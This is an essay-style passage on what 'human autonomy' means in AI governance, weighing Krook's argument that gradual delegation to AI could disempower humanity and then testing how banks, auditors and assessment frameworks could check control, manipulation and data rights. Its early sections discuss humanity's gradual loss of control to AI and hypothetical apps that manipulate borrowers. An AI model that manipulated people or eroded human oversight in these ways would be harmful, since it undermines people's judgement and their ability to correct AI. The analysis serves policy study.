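In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook argues that a loss of autonomy could be an existential risk, a threat on the scale of human extinction, even if AI always acted in people's interests. Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run the affairs of an adult it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, with her father in control of her money and work, while she continued to tour the world. The argument goes roughly as follows:

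1. AI will become better than people at making most decisions.
2. People will hand over more and more decisions, and institutions will come to prefer the machines' choices.
3. People will lose the skills they no longer use, and with them the ability to take decisions back.
4. Someone who no longer directs her own life has lost her autonomy, and nothing can adequately compensate her for that.
5. Therefore, humanity faces an existential loss.

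AI has improved so quickly since Krook wrote that the first premise is now probably the least doubtful. The second and fourth seem to conflict. Krook expects people to delegate because it will be "illogical" to decide for themselves and get worse results. But if nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, accepting worse results is logical. The premises are consistent only if each delegation is sensible by itself but all of them together are not. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local, often rational delegations.

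To support the fourth premise, Krook cites slave owners' claim that their slaves were happy and replies that people in captivity can't be truly happy. That reply is hard to prove, and the argument doesn't need it, because a republican can say that a slave is unfree however happy he is. The same reasoning would apply to people under a benevolent AI if they could not overrule or dismiss it.

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is the most difficult, because Krook defines autonomy in terms of one person's life, while the conclusion is about humanity. The conclusion could mean that nearly everyone loses autonomy in Krook's sense, or that people lose the ability to make decisions together about their future.

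If "human autonomy" means the autonomy of nearly every human being, its loss has to be very widespread and lasting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classes disempowerment as existential only if the loss of agency is extensive and permanent and people have no realistic way to restore it. Krook's evidence is far from showing a loss on this scale. It includes dating apps, song recommendations and a study in which 23.1% of students said they used ChatGPT to draft assignments.

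Spears also got her freedom back, but she could appeal to a court, and her fans campaigned for her. If all of humanity were under guardianship, nobody would be left outside it to object on people's behalf or teach them the skills they had lost. A loss can therefore be harder to reverse when everyone suffers it than when one person does, which supports Krook's step. But all children start without these skills and acquire them within about twenty years. A loss of skill would become permanent only if people also lost the means to teach it or the power to use it.

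If the conclusion is that people lose the ability to decide their future together, losses of individual autonomy are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The residents of the town kept control of their private lives but lost their common authority. Conversely, people might let assistants choose their meals, partners and careers, and still vote to ban the assistants. Krook writes that citizens without autonomy can't vote freely. That may be true of people who have lost all independent judgement. But someone who lets an app choose her dinner can still assess a candidate, and Krook would need evidence that delegating such choices leads people to stop judging candidates for themselves.

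*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests a more plausible connection. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which, for example, AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to value judgements that are not authentically hers. Gradual disempowerment is more permanent and affects the structure of society. Situational disempowerment could contribute to it through competition. If people working with AI were faster and produced better work than people working alone, employers would choose them even if their work no longer reflected human values. Situational disempowerment would then spread because it was profitable. The study does not show that this is happening.

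Chin and colleagues accept that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. They therefore define humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. A sceptic might say that humanity has never had any such autonomy to lose, but people do sometimes use this capacity. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The capacity is patchy and unequal, but losing it permanently would still be a disaster.

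### The individualist's reply

An individualist can accept that the town lost something and still insist that only its residents matter, because a town does not suffer or make plans. If the town's authority is valuable, that is because it gives each resident an equal say, protects her from other people's power and helps her live well. On this view, the town's loss is a small loss of autonomy for each of its 30,000 residents.

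This account of why groups matter is plausible, but examining a group's members separately may not show what has happened to the group. A choir matters only to its singers and listeners, but testing each singer's voice won't reveal that the choir has stopped meeting. An individualist who thinks people are entitled to an equal say in common affairs must therefore also check whether elections and councils still decide anything.

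The individualist also argues that collective rule can override a person's autonomy. The town's residents could regain full control of their council and then vote to require every resident to share their medical records with an AI system. A group's authority over its common affairs doesn't give it the right to decide everything about its members. It is also often unclear which group should decide. A region might vote for a data centre because it would bring jobs, even though the one village whose water it would use objects.

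Relational accounts carry a similar danger. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They recognise that this limits their education and mobility, but value the standing it gives them. If their social conditions alone mean they lack autonomy, officials may feel entitled to disregard what they say they want. Narayan therefore prefers a minimal definition, on which a normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious impairment or someone literally coerces her. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) likewise argues that constitutive accounts fail to limit paternalism and can recommend actions that reinforce oppression.

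Narayan's definition is a good guide to when a government may overrule someone's choice, but a poor one to what AI companies owe people. By that standard, a customer chooses autonomously even if an app skilfully manipulates them, and so does an applicant who accepts bad terms from the only bank in town. We can respect both decisions and still hold the companies responsible for the conditions in which people made them. Similarly, an official could leave a Pirzadi woman's choice alone while making sure that she could go to school if she changed her mind.

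## What each meaning would have us check and protect

If a bank promises to respect human autonomy in its lending, the tests and safeguards it needs depend on what it means by autonomy. The table applies the three main meanings to the workshop loan.

| Reading | What would count as a violation | What evidence would show it | Which safeguard fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nobody at the bank can correct or stop the scoring software in time | How many deliberately wrong scores employees catch and reverse | Reviewers with training, time and authority, and a way to lend without the software |
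| Rational self-governance | The bank's app gets her to borrow by distorting or bypassing her judgement | Whether borrowers understand the terms, and stand by the loan once they know how the app influenced them | Honest deadlines, clear terms and time to reconsider |
| Informational self-determination | The bank obtains or uses data about her without her permission or another proper legal basis | Records of where each item came from and what the bank used it for | Limits on purpose, notice to her, and ways to correct the data or object |

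To collect this evidence, the bank would have to test its employees, question its borrowers and inspect its records. If it did only one of these, it would learn almost nothing about the other two readings. None of the rows guarantees the applicant a fair chance to open her workshop. She also needs a way to contest a refusal, and preferably a choice of lenders.

### When one safeguard weakens another

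Suppose the software gives the applicant a low score because her income varies from month to month. An employee who sees only the score and her average income can't tell whether her business is failing or seasonal. A year of bank statements would show that she earns most of her money before Christmas and always pays her bills. It would also show payments to a clinic, a church and a divorce lawyer, so giving the employee the statements would improve human control but reduce the applicant's privacy.

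The bank could reduce the conflict by letting her choose which documents to submit when she contests a score. It could also use software to extract her monthly income and hide everything else, but then the employee would be relying on another program.

Deleting data can cause the opposite problem. If the bank erases refused applications after a month, it protects the applicants' data but can't find out a year later that the software had been turning away seasonal workers by mistake.

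Research on self-governance can also conflict with control over personal data. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have little access to records of how people actually use chatbots and AI companions, which makes it hard to evaluate the effects independently. Companies could give researchers the conversations, but users may have confided things they never meant a researcher to read. Asking for volunteers would respect users' control over their data, but the people who depend most on a companion may be the least likely to volunteer.

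A safeguard can also protect a person's judgement but reduce her opportunities. If the law made every borrower wait a day before signing, the applicant would have time to notice that the app had rushed her, but she might lose the premises for her workshop to a tenant who could pay at once. Letting her waive the delay would help her secure the premises, but the app could then rush her into waiving it.

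### Why autonomy is harder to measure than fairness

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) lists three common measures of fairness: disparate impact, equal opportunity and statistical parity. Statistical parity requires a system to approve different groups at the same rate. If a bank approves loans for 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, it misses parity by 15 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, which is harder to calculate because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

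Lee and colleagues note that improving one of these measures can make another worse. But once a bank has chosen a measure, two auditors with the same data should get the same number.

Some parts of autonomy are nearly as easy to count. An auditor can calculate the share of wrong scores that employees reversed, or the number of times the bank passed on data without permission. Rational self-governance is much harder to measure, partly because it depends on what a person would think after proper reflection, and the bank has no record of that. Asking the borrower may also change her answer. If the bank explains how its app influenced her and asks whether she stands by her decision to take the loan, she may start to doubt a choice she had been happy with, or defend a bad one to avoid feeling foolish.

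Auditors also need a standard for acceptable influence. Checking for manipulation requires a moral judgement in each case, whereas checking for fairness requires one mostly when someone chooses the measure. A message that interest rates may rise next month could be useful information or a way to hurry a nervous borrower, depending on its timing, its wording and whether it is true.

Averages can also hide harm to a person's autonomy. Measures of fairness usually compare how a system treats groups, so rates suit them well, but autonomy belongs to each person. If messages from a bank's app help 90 out of 100 borrowers think more carefully and push the other 10 into loans they would reject on reflection, the bank has manipulated those 10 people, even though the average borrower may be better off.

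Bengio and colleagues say there is no consensus definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI, and give this as one reason why AI's effects on autonomy are hard to evaluate. They offer their own definition, in which competence supports both authenticity and agency. But the studies they discuss measure different things. The endoscopy study measured how often doctors found growths, and the writing experiment measured opinions. Another study used a questionnaire to ask 666 people about their own critical thinking. Heavier users of AI scored lower, though people who dislike effortful thinking may also be more inclined to use AI. Nobody can combine these results into one estimate of how much autonomy people have lost.

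A shared definition would make future studies easier to compare, but it would not fill the other gaps that Bengio and colleagues describe. Few studies follow the same people for long, so researchers often can't tell whether a change is a brief adjustment to a new tool or a lasting loss. They also have no good way to detect whether many small individual losses are adding up to a change in society, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues consider highly speculative. Meanwhile, organisations can test for narrower problems, for example through the proposed "reliance drill", in which an employer periodically checks whether its staff depend too heavily on AI.

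### Feeling in charge and being in charge

Researchers often study autonomy by asking people how free or capable they feel. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, calls this subjective sense of meaningful freedom "perceived autonomy". The review distinguishes it from "material autonomy", which is having real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it.

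A person's sense of control can differ from the control she actually has. The bank's app might let the applicant move sliders for the size and length of her loan, although the software has already determined what she can get. She might then feel that she had designed the loan herself. Another applicant might have an enforceable right to contest a refusal but feel powerless because nobody told her about that right.

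Confidence can be just as misleading. The review describes a study by Kollerup and colleagues of chatbots that encouraged people to reflect on their health. The participants became more confident in their ability to manage it, but some of this confidence was unjustified. They overestimated how well they could diagnose themselves and put off getting medical help. The chatbots would have seemed successful if participants had only been asked how capable they felt.

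People's feelings can also be an accurate warning. In another study in the review, users of recommender systems felt that a "puppet master" controlled them and had decided their apparent choices in advance. The review cites this as an example of systems that create an illusion of freedom, but these users had evidently recognized the illusion.

Of the four kinds of risk in the review, risks to agency and autonomy came up most often, in 72 of the 102 papers. This count includes risks that researchers only raised when discussing their results, so it reflects how often researchers are concerned about autonomy rather than how often AI reduces it.

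Perceived autonomy still matters, because someone who believes she can't refuse is unlikely to do so even if she can. But it is weak evidence of material autonomy. Testing what happens when people object would give better evidence. The bank could ask volunteers to apply with a known error in their files, and record how many of them got it corrected and how long it took. The number of ordinary complaints would be harder to interpret, since a low number could mean that the bank makes few mistakes or that applicants have given up complaining.

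### Prunkl's two questions

Prunkl suggests that policymakers consider whether using an AI system leads to an "unwarranted distortion" of someone's beliefs, motivations or decisions. Prunkl also suggests considering whether it limits basic liberties or opportunities, or prevents people from carrying out decisions that matter to their lives.

The question about distortion covers most of rational self-governance. The question about liberties and opportunities covers much of individual self-determination, including obstacles like the woman's need for her husband's signature. The two questions cover human control and informational self-determination less well. If a bank secretly buys an applicant's data and then grants her the loan, it has probably neither distorted her decision nor deprived her of an opportunity. The same is true if software that nobody can correct grants the loan. But Prunkl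 counts large-scale surveillance as a loss of freedom, so the questions would cover more serious misuse of data.

The answers to the two questions depend on what counts as "unwarranted" and "basic". Prunkl acknowledges this and wants policymakers to decide in advance which influences are permissible and which options are essential, and to tell citizens about any trade-offs. The questions are therefore better suited to planning a law or an assessment than to carrying one out. Prunkl does not apply them to an actual system.

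### Thirty-nine questions for organisations

*Asking the right questions* (Subías-Beltrán, Unceta and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed tool, a set of 39 diagnostic questions that link design choices to dimensions of autonomy and to the stages of making a decision. *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, an article from Esade, the business school where Unceta works, explains that managers, business teams, developers and designers share responsibility for the answers. Sharing it is useful because a developer may not know why the company wants people to spend more time in its app, and a manager may not know how the software achieves this.

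In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, published six months earlier, Subías-Beltrán and colleagues provide such questions about 14 possible effects of machine learning. Many concern self-governance, such as whether a system makes default decisions for its users, can change how they see themselves, or requires particular skills to use. Others concern data, including whether people can have a system forget them. None is about whether the company that runs a system can stop it.

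The questions are also about "end users", which in the loan example could mean the employee who uses the scoring software or the applicant who is affected by the result. A developer could answer every question conscientiously while thinking only of the employee.

Esade says the framework treats autonomy as a "measurable design property". That seems too strong, at least for the earlier questions. Two honest developers could disagree about whether a credit score changes how applicants see themselves, and the question gives them no way to settle it. The question is useful because they would have to think about it and write down their reasons. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues illustrate how organisations could apply the 39 questions, but an illustration can't show whether different teams would give similar answers or whether users would end up with more autonomy.

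### A catalogue that joins autonomy to control

The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* gives assessors a full procedure, which starts with rating how strongly an application could limit people's ability to understand a situation or to act. Software that changes carers' voices so that patients with dementia think they are talking to a relative gets a high rating, a personalised news stream a medium one, and a route planner a low one. If the rating is low, assessors can skip the rest of the "autonomy and control" dimension.

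For other applications, the developer must document how it divides tasks between people and the software. The catalogue classes automated lending as "human-on-the-loop" if people can override the decisions afterwards. It also requires the developer to describe what would happen if the software became unavailable. That description would reveal if a bank could legally switch off its software but had dismissed everyone who knew how to lend without it.

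The catalogue covers human control most thoroughly. It covers part of self-governance by requiring developers to inform people and to consider whether users might trust the software too much or become emotionally attached to it. It leaves out the loss of professional skills, which it treats as a higher-level issue, and puts data protection in a separate dimension. A bank could therefore do well on "autonomy and control" while failing on informational self-determination, though a full assessment should reveal the failure.

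Unlike many accounts of oversight, the catalogue also covers people who don't use the software. The developer must document how these people can complain and whether a complaint can lead to the software being changed or shut down. This would give the loan applicant some influence of her own. But much of the evidence is documentation, and a well-written complaints procedure may still fail in practice. The catalogue is a set of instructions for assessments, so it can't show how well those assessments work.

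The question bank by Lee and colleagues, which has 245 detailed questions, has been used more. They tried an early version on eight AI projects in 2023 and later used a revised one with 28 companies. The bank puts autonomy under "human-centred values", which has 17 questions, nine of them about human oversight. Privacy and security have 47 questions of their own.

The trials helped Lee and colleagues improve the structure and wording of the question bank, but interviewers used only three to five questions per ethical principle for each of the eight projects. The trials show that teams can work with such questions, but they don't show that good answers mean people have more autonomy. Lee and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking, and recommend asking for evidence.

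### Should rules use the word at all?

These difficulties are a reason to remove "human autonomy" from binding rules. A bank can follow a rule that requires it to let applicants contest a score, or one that forbids it to invent deadlines. If a rule only requires it to respect autonomy, the bank may choose whichever meaning is easiest to satisfy, and it can't predict what a regulator will punish. Esade complains that the EU's AI Act treats autonomy as a guiding principle without explaining how to put it into practice. But the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and its oversight requirements can protect parts of autonomy without defining the word.

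The best argument for keeping a general term is that lists of specific duties have gaps. In the German census case, the complainants' appeals to specific freedoms failed, but the court could still protect them from a new danger created by computers because the constitution also broadly guarantees dignity and personality.

A shared purpose also helps when safeguards conflict. The rules on oversight and data protection don't by themselves settle how much of the applicant's bank statement the employee should see. If both exist partly so that the applicant can run her own life, that is a reason to let her decide which pages to show. *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (Prunkl, 2024) likewise proposes a framework that connects seemingly separate concerns about autonomy and highlights their differences.

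German lawmakers may not need "autonomy" for this, because dignity or personality can play the same role, as they did in the German case. But dignity is broader than autonomy, and it gives less guidance on whether the applicant herself should choose the pages.

It seems best to keep "human autonomy" in a law's stated aims and use more specific terms in its duties. Each duty should specify whose decision or data it protects and who must act. Drafters could check this by deleting the term from the duties and seeing whether anyone's obligations become unclear. If they do, the drafters used the term in place of a rule they still have to write.
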